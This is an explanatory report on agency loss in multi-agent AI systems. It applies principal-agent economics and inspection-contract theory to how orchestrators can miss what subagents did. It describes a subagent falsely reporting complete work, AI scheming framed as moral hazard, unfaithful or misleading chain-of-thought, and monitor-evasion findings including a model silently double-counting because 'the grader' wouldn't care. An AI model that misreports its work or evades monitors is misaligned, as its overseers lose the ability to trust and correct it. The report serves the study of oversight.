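# Agency loss when AI agents delegate to other AI agents

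## What is agency loss?

Agency loss is the gap between the outcome someone wants when they delegate a task and the outcome that the party doing the task brings about. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to study people who act on behalf of others, such as managers who run a firm for its shareholders or officials who carry out laws for a legislature. The idea is now also used in artificial intelligence, because many AI systems now consist of several agents that delegate work to one another. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, such as those for opening files, running code or searching the web. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

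An invented example, which this report will use again, shows the parts of agency loss. A user asks an AI agent to review the 40 files of a software project for security faults. The agent gives 20 files to each of two other agents. One reads all 20 of its files and reports on them, but the other stops after 12 and reports that it has reviewed all 20. The original agent combines the two reports, lists the faults they mention, and tells the user that the review covered all 40 files. Eight files have not been read, and nothing in the message would lead the user to suspect it.

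The principal is the party that hands over a task, and the agent is the party that carries it out. The AI agent in the middle is an orchestrator, which divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. The two agents below it are subagents. Opening a file is an intermediate action, a step between receiving the task and reporting on it. The message "20 files reviewed" is a work report, the agent's own account of what it did. The orchestrator is both the user's agent and the subagents' principal. It receives a false report as principal and passes it on to the user as agent, perhaps without any reason to doubt it. The user is worse off because of the conduct of a subagent they never dealt with.

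### Where the idea came from

The complaint is much older than the theory. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, begin with a passage from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that company directors manage other people's money and cannot be expected to guard it as partners guard their own. The two economists then defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and gives it some authority to decide. If both parties look to their own interests, the agent will not always decide as the principal would wish. The principal can spend money to limit the damage. Jensen and Meckling call this monitoring, and they count budget limits, pay policies and operating rules under it as well as plain observation. The agent may spend money too, to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation for bad. That is bonding, and a management that hires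 outside auditors to vouch for its accounts is doing something of the kind. Some divergence usually survives both efforts. The money value of what the principal still loses by it is the residual loss, and the three together make up agency cost:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Jensen and Meckling analyse only owners and top managers, but they note in a footnote that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, since a manager also cannot perfectly control the divisional vice presidents he or she depends on. They thought the lower levels were harder to analyse because duties there vary more and explicit contracts specify them less often. An orchestrator and its subagents are at one of these lower levels.

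Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, made what the principal can observe central to the theory. He starts from the fact that a contract can tie pay only to things the parties can observe. If the principal could observe every action, the contract could penalise the wrong ones, and the principal and agent would reach the first best, the benchmark against which economists measure any loss. Full observation is generally "either impossible or prohibitively costly", so the parties settle for a second best.

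Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. The owner sees only the running time, which also depends on luck. In Holmstrom's numerical version, if the owner could see the effort, the best contract would be a fixed wage for an effort of 1, in the model's units. When the owner can't see it, a fixed wage gives the repairman no reason to exert himself. His pay has to rise with the running time, which exposes him to a risk he dislikes, and the best contract available then gets an effort of only ½.

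Political scientists encountered the same problem in legislatures. The US Congress leaves much of the detail of its laws to executive agencies. In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), Kiewiet and McCubbins used economic and management theory to argue that a body can delegate in this way without giving its power away, contrary to the conventional view. In a later article, *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins says that an agency loss occurs when the agent's choices are worse than they might be from the principal's perspective. This happens when the agent can act without asking first, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective check on the action afterwards. McCubbins also observes that people who receive a task often hand part of it on, as when a doctor sends a patient to a specialist.

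A parliamentary democracy is a chain of such hand-overs. *Parliamentary Government and Corporatism at the Crossroads* (Rommetvedt and Veggeland, 2017), a study of Norwegian farm policy, traces the chain from voters to parliament, then to the government, and then to civil servants. Everyone in the middle is the agent of one party and the principal of the next, as the orchestrator is. Rommetvedt and Veggeland speak of agency loss when agents behave differently from how the principal would ideally like.

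In a 2001 encyclopedia entry, the political scientist Arthur Lupia defined agency loss by its results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give his definition as the difference between the best outcome, which is the one the principal wants, and the worse outcome the agent achieves.

### Hidden action and hidden information

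A principal can lack two kinds of information, which differ in timing. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* describes hidden action as a game in which both sides have the same information when they agree to a contract, but one of them later does something the other cannot observe. Economists call this moral hazard. The standard example is an employee who puts in little effort when no one is monitoring the work. In the 40-file case, the hidden action is the second subagent's decision to stop after 12 files.

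Hidden information, or adverse selection, exists before the contract is made. The seller of a used car knows whether it is sound and the buyer does not, so the seller of a bad car can ask the price of a good one. Buyers learn to expect bad cars and offer less, and owners of good cars stop selling. A similar problem would arise among AI agents if an orchestrator assigned files to a subagent without being able to tell beforehand that the subagent is poor at reading the programming language used in half of them.

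Hidden action and the choice of a bad agent call for different remedies. Closer monitoring of the work can help with hidden action, but it comes too late to help the principal choose an agent. For that, the principal needs a test that separates good candidates from bad ones beforehand. The two problems can also occur together, as when a subagent that is bad at the task stops early.

### Loss, cost and surplus

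Lupia's distance becomes a quantity once the principal's own valuation of outcomes supplies the scale:

agency loss = V(intended) − V(realised)

Here V is the value the principal places on an outcome. Suppose the user in the invented case values each properly reviewed file at $10. The intended outcome is then worth $400 and the actual outcome $320, so the agency loss is $80. That figure is probably too low, because the user also wrongly believes the review is complete. Instead of sending the eight unread files out again, the user may release the software with a serious fault in one of them, and the damage could be many times $80.

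If no agent could have reviewed 40 files in the time allowed, part of the shortfall comes from the user's expectations and would have arisen without any delegation. The intended outcome in the formula should therefore be one that was achievable, as the first best is. Luck can also affect the result. The eight unread files might happen to contain no faults, in which case the software would be as safe as if the subagent had read everything, even though it departed from its instructions. Treating V as an expected value, taken before anyone knows where the faults lie, keeps this luck from affecting the measure.

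Agency loss also depends on whose values V represents. If the orchestrator had told both subagents to skim and both had done so, there would be no loss measured against the orchestrator's instructions, but the user, who wanted a careful review, would have lost a good deal. Loss can be measured at each link in the chain, but because the orchestrator works for the user, the system as a whole should be judged by the user's values.

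For the same reason, agency loss does not measure harm to the world at large. If a fraudster asks an AI agent to draft a deceptive prospectus and the agent refuses, the fraudster suffers an agency loss even though the refusal protects investors.

Agency cost includes the agency loss plus any spending on checking and proving the work. Suppose the user spends $15 on spot checks, and the firm that runs the subagents spends $5 on attaching a passage from every file to the report as proof of reading. The second subagent now reads 17 of its files and skips three. The agency loss falls from $80 to $30, and the agency cost is $50, which is the $30 loss plus the $20 spent on checking and proving. Agency loss and agency cost can move in opposite directions. A user who personally reread all 40 files could bring the loss to zero, but the rereading would cost so much that there would be little point in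 delegating.

Writers define these terms differently. McCubbins separates agency costs from agency losses and includes the agent's salary and expenses among the costs. Jensen and Meckling treat the loss, which they call residual loss, as part of agency costs. Residual loss is also narrower than agency loss as defined by the formula, because it covers only what remains after both sides have chosen the best amount of monitoring and bonding. The $80 from the unchecked review would count as residual loss only if checking nothing had been the best policy.

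Lost total surplus is different again, because it takes in the agent's side. If the firm that runs the subagents saved $4 of computing by leaving eight files unread, the parties together lost $76 while the user lost $80. Holmstrom's repairman shows that the difference can be large. Holmstrom measures welfare in that example as the owner's expected gain plus half the repairman's, and the sum falls from ¾ in the first best to 9/16 in the second. His formulas also allow the sum to be taken apart. The owner's share drops from ¾ to 3/16, three times the fall in the joint figure, while the repairman, who works less hard for slightly higher average pay, comes out ahead. (This holds the weights on the two parties fixed. If the repairman had to end up equally well off in both cases, the owner would bear the whole loss.)

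From here on, agency loss means the fall in value to the principal, given how much the principal chose to check the agent. Agency cost means that loss plus whatever either side spends on checking the agent or showing that it is reliable.

### Carrying the idea over to AI agents

In their January 2026 position paper, Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat systems of AI agents as principal-agent problems, whether the principal is a person or another language model. They write that earlier work on multi-agent machine learning had little need for a theory of conflicting interests because researchers assumed that the parts of a system shared an objective. The paper contains no experiments of its own.

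They define a delegated multi-agent system as a principal agent and a set of sub-agents. The principal chooses how to break the overall task into subtasks and assigns each one to a sub-agent. Each sub-agent produces an output from its local context (the text in front of it) and whatever it finds out while working. The principal observes these outputs and combines them into a single outcome by some procedure, such as a vote. The 40-file review fits this definition closely. The orchestrator splits the files into two lots of 20, sees two reports, and joins their lists. On this definition it observes only the outputs, so a report on 20 files looks the same to it whether the sub-agent read 20 or 12.

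The definition does not include goals, but Rauba and colleagues consider them when they set two conditions for such a system to become a principal-agent problem. The first is information asymmetry, meaning that the sub-agents hold private information that the principal can observe only by using extra resources. The second is that the sub-agents' goals diverge from the principal's. Rauba and colleagues say the asymmetry is harmless if incentives align fully and the agents report truthfully. As evidence for the second condition, they cite other researchers' tests, many in simulated settings, in which language models deceived people or worked against them when their goals conflicted.

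Their main case is scheming, AI safety researchers' term for an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its principals do not share. Rauba and colleagues think some of the vocabulary in the scheming literature is unnecessary. They consider "covert subversion", where a system already acts against its principal and hides the fact, to be ordinary moral hazard. They consider "deferred subversion", where a system behaves well until it has won trust and autonomy and then uses them for its own ends, to be adverse selection. They hope the connection will be useful in practice, since economists have studied both problems for decades and have designed rules and incentives against them.

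The translation is imperfect, as they acknowledge. In economics, the signing of a contract separates hidden information from hidden action, but a language model signs no contract. They suggest that a model's public release might serve as the equivalent. That suits a developer deciding whether to trust a new model. It is less useful inside a running system, where the orchestrator may delegate work many times in an hour. There, the moment a subagent receives its task is a more natural dividing line.

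The invented case clearly meets the first condition, because the orchestrator could learn that the second subagent stopped at 12 only from that subagent's own record of its steps. Whether it meets the second depends on why the subagent stopped. The subagent may have had some aim of its own, or it may have run out of room for more text and written the report that usually follows a finished review. The user has 32 reviewed files either way, and the economic framing is open to dispute on whether agency loss requires diverging goals.

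## What stays hidden when one AI agent delegates to another?

The orchestrator in the 40-file review never detects that one of its subagents stopped after 12 files. Whether it could have done so depends on what the software passes between the agents, and the companies that make such software publish a good deal about this. This section traces delegation from start to finish in Claude Code, a widely used coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, as it stood in November 2026.

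### The path of a delegated subtask

An orchestrator delegates by writing a brief for a subagent. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*, the brief is the only content that the orchestrator itself passes down at the start, so it must include any file paths, error messages and earlier decisions the subagent needs. The orchestrator can't see how the subagent will interpret the brief. If the brief asks for a review of 20 files without specifying how thorough the review should be, the subagent decides, and the orchestrator learns of that choice only if it asks or the subagent mentions it.

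The subagent then starts with a fresh context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic, this window normally holds the subagent's own standing instructions, the brief, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. Little of this is new to the orchestrator, which knows the project files too. But the subagent lacks the user's conversation with the orchestrator and the files the orchestrator has already read. If the user mentioned earlier that the login code worried them most, the subagent won't know unless the orchestrator put it in the brief. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a similar set-up, one of those used to test the Claude Opus 5 model, in which each subagent sees the lead agent's instructions but not the original task.

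Claude Code also offers forks, which are subagents that inherit the whole conversation so far, including what the user said. A fork's tool calls still stay out of the orchestrator's context window, so the orchestrator can see no more of a fork's work than of any other subagent's.

The subagent then opens files, searches and runs commands, and every result goes into its own context window. In the representative figures from Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the orchestrator sends a 120-token brief, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files, and 420 tokens come back, plus a short note of token counts and duration. The reply is about 7% as long as the files. That isn't a loss in itself, since a good summary leaves out what doesn't matter, but the orchestrator cannot tell from the summary whether the subagent judged the rest unimportant or never read it. The note helps a little, because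 reading 12 files usually takes fewer tokens than reading 20, but the orchestrator would need some idea of how long the files are to notice that some were skipped.

Only the subagent's final message returns to the delegating agent. Claude Code first scans that message for text that imitates the system's own messages or mentions permission settings, because a file the subagent read might contain planted instructions. The scan does not compare the message with the work the subagent did. In one permission setting, auto mode, a classifier reviews both the work and the report before delivery, but it applies the session's rules about which actions to allow, and a subagent that skips eight files has probably not broken those rules.

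The software does flag some unfinished work. If a subagent reaches a preset limit on its number of turns, Claude Code marks its output as partial. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a batch feature in which each worker must file one result. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that Codex records an error for any worker that exits without filing. If the second subagent had reached a turn limit at file 12, the orchestrator would have received a flag. A subagent that stops early on its own and files a confident report triggers neither safeguard.

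The orchestrator may then summarise the report again for the user. Subagents can also delegate in turn, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, and in an ordinary terminal session only the top subagent's summary reaches the user. (Whether each layer adds to the loss is a separate question.)

Much of what the orchestrator doesn't receive still exists. Claude Code saves each subagent's trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and results, in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default. For most subagents, the orchestrator also receives an ID that it can use to resume the subagent and question it. The resumed subagent still has access to its earlier tool calls, results and reasoning, but its answer is another work report. Two built-in subagents, for exploring code and for planning, return no ID, so the orchestrator can't question them afterwards.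 An orchestrator with access to the user's files could presumably verify the work by opening the trace itself and counting the files. The user can also read the trace, and Codex has a command for switching to a subagent's thread while it runs.

In a long task, a subagent may no longer have all of its own work in its context window. When the window fills up, Claude Code compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary, which removes the full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning from the window. If the orchestrator resumes the subagent after that, the subagent may answer partly from the summary.

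Claude Code records the text that the delegated model reads and writes, but the orchestrator cannot get the computation that happens inside the model in between, even by asking for it.

### Why some of it goes unobserved

Rauba and colleagues argue that when a subagent makes a decision, the principal does not observe some relevant information about what the subagent knew and what it did with that knowledge. Their first premise is that subagents receive task-specific inputs, which nobody automatically shares with the principal at that moment. Subagents also have different prompts, their own reasoning, and sometimes different tools. Claude Code's separate windows fit this premise closely. The second premise is that a fully informed principal would need to access and process every intermediate step of every agent.

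The premises establish that full observation takes a lot of resources, but the conclusion also requires a reason to think a principal usually won't commit them. Rauba and colleagues offer one in their reply to critics, arguing that without monitoring costs there would be little reason to delegate at all. That seems too strong. Anthropic's list of subagent benefits includes working in parallel and restricting each subagent to certain tools, and an orchestrator could get both while reading every trace. It would, however, lose another listed benefit, keeping bulky material out of the main conversation, if it read everything.

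The second premise also sets a higher standard than many checks require. The orchestrator needs only a list of opened files to catch the subagent that stopped at 12. It would need far more to learn whether the subagent read those 12 carefully, and even a complete trace might not show that.

The obstacles to full observation depend on who the principal is. For a person, the first is time, because monitoring is impractical if following the agent's work takes longer than doing the task. Rauba and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that language models could complete tasks that take people about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier, and they expect checking to take longer as tasks grow. Using several agents adds to the work a person must check, and Claude Code lets 20 subagents run at once by default. The second obstacle is that models reach many decisions through internal calculations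 that people largely cannot follow, even with unlimited time. The reasoning a model writes out may not match those calculations.

An AI principal has less trouble with time, because its operator can run it for longer, but it is limited by its context window. In the Opus 5 tests, Anthropic gave every agent, including the lead, a limit of 1 million tokens and set no cap on the number of subagents. Two subagents that used their full allowance would together have handled more text than the lead could take in. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a lead agent could read the traces piece by piece, but they answer that language models tend to lose information in long inputs and that a lead agent reading everything would be redoing the work it delegated.

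Developers report the same difficulty in practice. OpenAI warns that a main conversation full of test logs and exploratory notes can become less reliable, because useful information gets buried and performance declines as less relevant text accumulates. It advises having subagents return summaries. In the economic model, Holmstrom's machine owner would reach the first best if he could watch the repairman for free, but an orchestrator that sees everything may do its own part of the job worse. Developers therefore deliberately hide the subagent's steps from the orchestrator.

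Larger context windows would reduce the problem but not remove it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that work through long tasks, distinguishes how much text a model can attend to at once from whether a system keeps information from one step to the next. The second depends on the harness, the software that runs the model, which may summarise or discard intermediate results at some risk to correctness. An orchestrator with a window of 10 million tokens would still receive only a 420-token report if the harness delivered nothing else.

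### Unread, misleading and unrecorded

Information can stay hidden from a principal in three ways. It may be in a readable record that nobody opens. It may be missing from a record that appears to contain it, as when a subagent's written reasoning leaves out what drove its answer. Or it may never take a readable form, as with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the computation that uses them.

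The eight skipped files stay hidden only because nobody has read the log. Claude Code logs each tool call as it happens, so the log would list the 12 opened files regardless of what the subagent reported.

Written reasoning is less dependable. Many models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer or act, and traces often include it. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether this text reveals what influenced an answer. They gave two models test questions with hints about the answer, then looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often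 wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

Those percentages may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. So omitting an influence doesn't prove that the written reasoning is unfaithful, but a reader who needed to know about the hint still wouldn't learn of it.

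Results from 2026 differ widely between models. The UK government's AI Security Institute had Claude models continue sessions in which an AI research agent was already undermining safety research, and measured how often a model's reasoning was inconsistent with its output. The rate was 15.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's own audit found fewer cases of unfaithful reasoning in Opus 5 than in its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but more reasoning that was hard for a person to follow.

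Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Researchers test this with instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases for long passages of reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By October, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases on shorter passages, where GPT-5.5 Thinking had reached 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These tests measure how well models can control their reasoning when told to, and AISI has published no figure for how often they do so unprompted in ordinary work.

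Reasoning that looks innocent can also mislead an AI that is checking another AI. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The result is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison covered or why the reviewer did worse. Exame also mentions other experiments in which the reasoning helped reviewers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In the 40-file review, the second subagent might have written that the last eight files were low-risk test code. An orchestrator that read this would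 have had a reason not to look further, whether or not the claim was true.

Models can do a growing amount of work without writing anything down. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take the student an estimated six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. A subagent with this ability could work out a good deal about a file, or about how much effort the task deserved, without leaving a trace.

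Rauba and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no technique by which existing language models could inspect and interpret one another's internal calculations. By July, Anthropic's researchers were using such a technique. They gave a Claude-based investigator a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into short English descriptions. In one test, a model auditing expenses found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's description of its activations at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model's final answer gave the double-counted total without any note.

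In that example, internal computation was partly readable, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers mostly examined an early version of Opus 5, using traces that other monitors had already flagged. They also had access to the model's internals, which an orchestrator normally lacks when it uses a subagent through another company's service. The descriptions are also a model's translations and could be wrong.

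### If software can log everything, is anything hidden?

A sceptic may object that hidden action is the wrong concept for software. Holmstrom's owner could not record the repairman's effort, but the program that handles an AI agent's tool calls can store every one, so the principal misses only what it chooses not to look at. Rauba and colleagues consider a closely related objection, that AI systems will one day observe their subagents completely. They reply that some information sits in internal representations that may stay uninterpretable, and that even if all of it could be interpreted, monitoring would still take enough resources for the information asymmetry to persist.

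The reply is, in effect, that logging turns a hidden action into one that takes effort to verify. This is right for records that nobody has read, and it supports much of the sceptic's case. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the effort it takes and the harm a missed fault would do. Here, a short program could have counted the opened files in the trace with almost no effort. A principal that could have found the eight missing files so easily has a weaker claim that the subagent's action was hidden from it.

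Misleading reasoning is harder to solve with money. The log records the text accurately, but paying someone to read more of it may not help them learn what drove the decision. The money has to go toward comparing the reasoning with other evidence, such as the tool calls or the finished work. That comparison can show that a subagent skipped a file, but it provides much weaker evidence of why the subagent skipped it, or how carefully it read a file that it did open.

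Ordinary logging doesn't capture computation that never becomes text. A developer could also store the activations, but these are a vast table of numbers, and interpreting them would require something like Anthropic's translation tool. Developers with access to the model may therefore be starting to be able to verify internal computation with extra work, but for most orchestrators it remains fully hidden action.

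The sceptic's case also depends on how much of an agent's work continues to appear in the log. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested models before their release and concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

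## Why does the principal not check everything?

The principal could easily have counted the files that the second subagent opened, but to find out whether the subagent read them carefully, it would have had to read them again itself. Economists have worked out how much checking is worth doing when each check takes a lot of work, and a small example shows most of their reasoning.

### A goldmine with a price on checking

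Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a goldmine owner who can't see how hard her worker works. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500 of gold. Working hard costs the worker the equivalent of $10 and raises the chance of the larger yield from one in three to two in three. This raises the expected yield from $1,000 to $1,500.

If the owner could watch the worker for free, she would pay him $10 for the effort and keep $1,490, which is the first best. If she can't watch him and pays a flat wage, he gains nothing from effort and shirks. He has no other job to go to in this example, so the lowest flat wage she can pay is zero. She then keeps $1,000, and the agency loss is $490.

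A bonus for the larger yield recovers most of this. Effort raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by one third, so a bonus of $30 adds $10 to his expected pay, which just covers the effort, assuming he works when indifferent. The owner pays the bonus two times in three, or $20 on average, and keeps $1,480. Rauba and colleagues use a bonus of $100, which leaves her about $1,433, but $30 is enough on their own figures.

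The bonus works because the owner can see the gold. The user who commissioned a security review can't see the faults it missed, at least until someone exploits one. To model this, suppose the owner can't tie pay to the yield, perhaps because nobody weighs the gold until long after payday. But she can pay an inspector K dollars to find out for certain whether the worker made an effort.

If she inspects every time, she spends K plus the $10 wage and keeps $1,490 − K. This is better than $1,000 as long as an inspection costs less than $490, but inspecting at random can be cheaper. Suppose she promises a wage w, which the worker forfeits if an inspector finds that he shirked, and she inspects with probability q. Shirking saves him $10 and costs him w with probability q, so he works if qw is at least 10. The lowest wage that achieves this is 10/q, and her expected spending is

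cost = 10/q + qK

If the principal inspects less often, she spends less on inspections but has to pay a higher wage, because a less likely penalty has to be larger. Her total cost is lowest when she inspects with probability q = √(10/K), where K is the cost of an inspection. If K is $10 or less, she should inspect every time. At K = $100, she inspects about 32% of the time, pays a wage of about $32, spends about another $32 on inspections, and keeps about $1,437. If she inspected every time, she would keep $1,390.

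She therefore leaves two-thirds of the work unchecked even though her inspector never makes a mistake. The worker makes an effort every time, because he can't know which days she will inspect. No gold is lost, and the remaining $53 gap to the first best consists of about $32 spent on inspections and about $22 in wages above what the effort costs him.

### Why she has to commit

Once the worker has made his effort, the owner would rather cancel the inspection, because it costs $100 and would find nothing wrong. Even if she were certain he had shirked, she would be spending $100 to save a $32 wage. A worker who realises this will ignore the threat of inspection and shirk. To get the $1,437, she has to bind herself to the inspection plan before he decides how hard to work.

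Tax authorities have the same difficulty, since auditing an honest taxpayer brings in no revenue. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can overcome this by delegating audit policy to a manager and rewarding the manager based on publicly observable totals. This achieves as much as full commitment would, and more than if the government kept control of the audits and committed itself to the same totals.

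How much a principal checks also depends on whether others can tell that it is keeping its promise to monitor. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economics paper on the policing of offences such as doping, shows that when several levels of monitoring lead to the same visible outcome, a principal can implement only the lowest of them. Raising the expected punishment can weaken deterrence, because it reduces the highest level of monitoring the principal can sustain.

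An AI system may be able to commit to random checks more easily than a mine owner. A developer can write the random draw into the software that runs the agents, so that the check happens even if the orchestrator would by then prefer to skip it. The goldmine example also overstates the problem, because an inspection there comes too late to recover any gold. In the 40-file review, a check that found the eight unread files would still be useful after the subagent had finished, because the orchestrator could send them out again. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2018) considers inspections that both motivate firms to maintain quality and tell the principal what the quality is. Its best policy for keeping firms at full effort is to inspect at random among those that haven't been inspected recently.

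All of this assumes that the agent cares about losing its pay. A language model may not respond to that threat, but the company that sells access to the model could lose revenue.

### Which results deserve a check

The mine owner picked her inspections blindly. A principal that sees something of the result before deciding can often do better.

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers an investor who can learn a firm's profit only by paying to verify it. If the firm's payment depended on an unverified report, the firm would report whatever profit led to the smallest payment. So the firm has to owe a fixed sum whenever the investor doesn't verify, and it will accept verification only if it then owes less. The investor therefore verifies when profits are low. Bonds work roughly this way, because the firm either pays a fixed amount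 or declares bankruptcy and auditors examine its books. Insurance with a deductible has the same structure, since the insurer investigates only when a loss is large enough for the customer to claim.

Townsend then showed that random verification can do even better, and he acknowledged that this weakened his first result. A firm that falsely reports a low profit is strictly worse off if caught, so the investor can occasionally skip verification without giving the firm a reason to lie.

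In Townsend's model, only the firm's profit is hidden. Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, reached a similar rule for hidden effort. In a variety of settings, the best policy is to investigate if and only if output falls below a critical level, even though the principal could investigate at random.

The goldmine shows why poor results are a good place to look. Suppose the owner learns the yield before she decides whether to inspect, still pays a wage that doesn't depend on it, and inspects only after a poor yield. Shirkers have poor yields twice as often as workers who make an effort, so each inspection is more likely to threaten a shirker. At $100 an inspection, she needs to inspect about 67% of poor yields, which is 22% of all jobs, and the wage falls to about $22. She keeps about $1,455, which is $18 more than when she inspects blindly. (Dye's own rule would have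 her inspect every poor yield, but he makes other assumptions, including a worker who dislikes risk.)

Neither rule carries over directly to AI agents. Dye's rule works only if poor work produces visibly poor results, and the second subagent's report looked no worse than an honest one. Townsend's rule depends on whether the agent gains by overstating or understating its results. In his model, the firm gains by understating its profit, so the investor verifies low reports. A subagent that stops early would gain, if at all, by overstating what it did, so by Townsend's reasoning the orchestrator should be most willing to check reports of complete success.

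A principal can also wait for someone else to notice a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called this approach fire alarms and called direct checking police patrols. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe patrols as centralised, active and costly. Members of Congress read documents, commission studies, make field observations and hold hearings. With fire alarms, Congress sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to monitor the agencies for it. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient for Congress, and that a legislature that seems to be neglecting its duty may be relying on them.

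For a user of AI agents, a fire alarm might be a customer's complaint, a failed payment or a crash. It takes little effort until it goes off, but someone has to notice the harm. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure that can occur when people delegate to agents. The failures that participants considered most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice, and people who hadn't experienced a failure rated it as less noticeable than those who had. These are opinions, not measured detection rates. If the participants are right, fire alarms will tend to miss the most severe failures, so those will need patrols.

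### Paying for a second look

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to companies that sell access to language models. The user is the principal and the company is the agent. A user may pay for answers from an expensive model while the company secretly uses a cheaper one and keeps the difference. The user would find this hard to detect from the answers alone.

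In this model, the user commits to a contract, and the company then chooses which model to run. The user first gets a coarse signal of quality, such as the length of the answer or the results of a few tests. Depending on that signal, the contract either sets the payment immediately or requires the user to buy a more accurate evaluation and pay according to its result. Payments can't be negative, so the user can withhold money but can't fine the company. The user wants to maximize value minus the payment and the cost of inspection.

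Inspection can cost as much as the user would gain from the work. In one of the paper's examples, a cheap model costs the company nothing and produces nothing of value, while a good model costs 1 and produces a value of 2. The coarse signal reveals nothing, and an inspection that reveals which model the company ran costs 1. In the first best, where the user needs no inspection, the user would pay 1 for the good model and gain 1. Without an inspection, however, the company has no reason to run the good model, so the user gains nothing. With one, the user spends 1 on the model and 1 on the inspection to get a value of 2, and again gains nothing. In ordinary contract models, by contrast, the principal sees the outcome for free and can always keep some of the gain by giving the agent a share of the proceeds.

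Random inspection, by contrast, can in theory cost almost nothing. In the goldmine example, suppose the owner pays the worker a prize only if an inspector confirms the effort. If she inspects 1% of the time, the prize has to be $1,000. The worker still expects $10, the inspections cost her $1 on average, and she keeps $1,489. If she inspects one time in a thousand and offers $10,000, she keeps $1,489.90. She can always gain a little by inspecting less and offering more, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues prove this in general for contracts where the user commits to inspection probabilities. Townsend had already noted a parallel with punishments, that if they could be severe enough, the chance of verification could be close to zero.

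Such contracts wouldn't work in practice, because the prize would exceed any real budget and even a slightly risk-averse agent would reject them. Saig and colleagues therefore consider two restrictions and show that either one guarantees that a best contract exists.

One restriction is that inspection can never raise the payment. This suits software, where a closer look tends to find faults. The mine owner's first random scheme followed this rule, since an inspection could only cost the worker his wage. The scheme therefore had a definite best inspection rate of 32%.

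The other restriction is that the user can't commit to an inspection rate, so the user must be willing to inspect when the time comes. The payments can be set up to ensure this. Suppose the mine owner agrees to pay $110 if she doesn't inspect, $10 if an inspection confirms the effort, and nothing if it reveals shirking. Skipping the $100 inspection no longer saves her anything, so her threat to inspect is credible. She keeps $1,390, the same as when she inspects every time, so the ability to commit to random inspection is worth about $47 in this example.

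Randomness can still help under either restriction. Saig and colleagues give an example where the best contract without randomness costs the user 6.6 in payments and inspections. With randomness, the cost falls to 6.375 (about 3% less) if inspection can't raise the payment, and to 6.315 (about 4% less) if the user can't commit to a rate. Saig and colleagues don't yet know how large the savings can get in general.

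Finding the best contract can also be hard. Suppose there are many ways to cheat, and an inspection after any given signal exposes only some of them. The user wants the smallest set of inspections that exposes them all, which is a classic NP-hard problem, meaning it has no known efficient solution. Saig and colleagues use it to prove that even guaranteeing the user a fixed fraction of the best possible result is NP-hard. This guarantee is still NP-hard when inspections are random and the user can't commit to a rate.

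The problem is manageable when there are only a few models to choose from, such as three, or only a few possible evaluation results. It is also manageable when the two evaluations are independent, the user wants the most expensive model, and more expensive models are reliably more likely to score better. An orchestrator whose subagents could cut corners in hundreds of ways might be closer to the hard case.

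#### Two case studies

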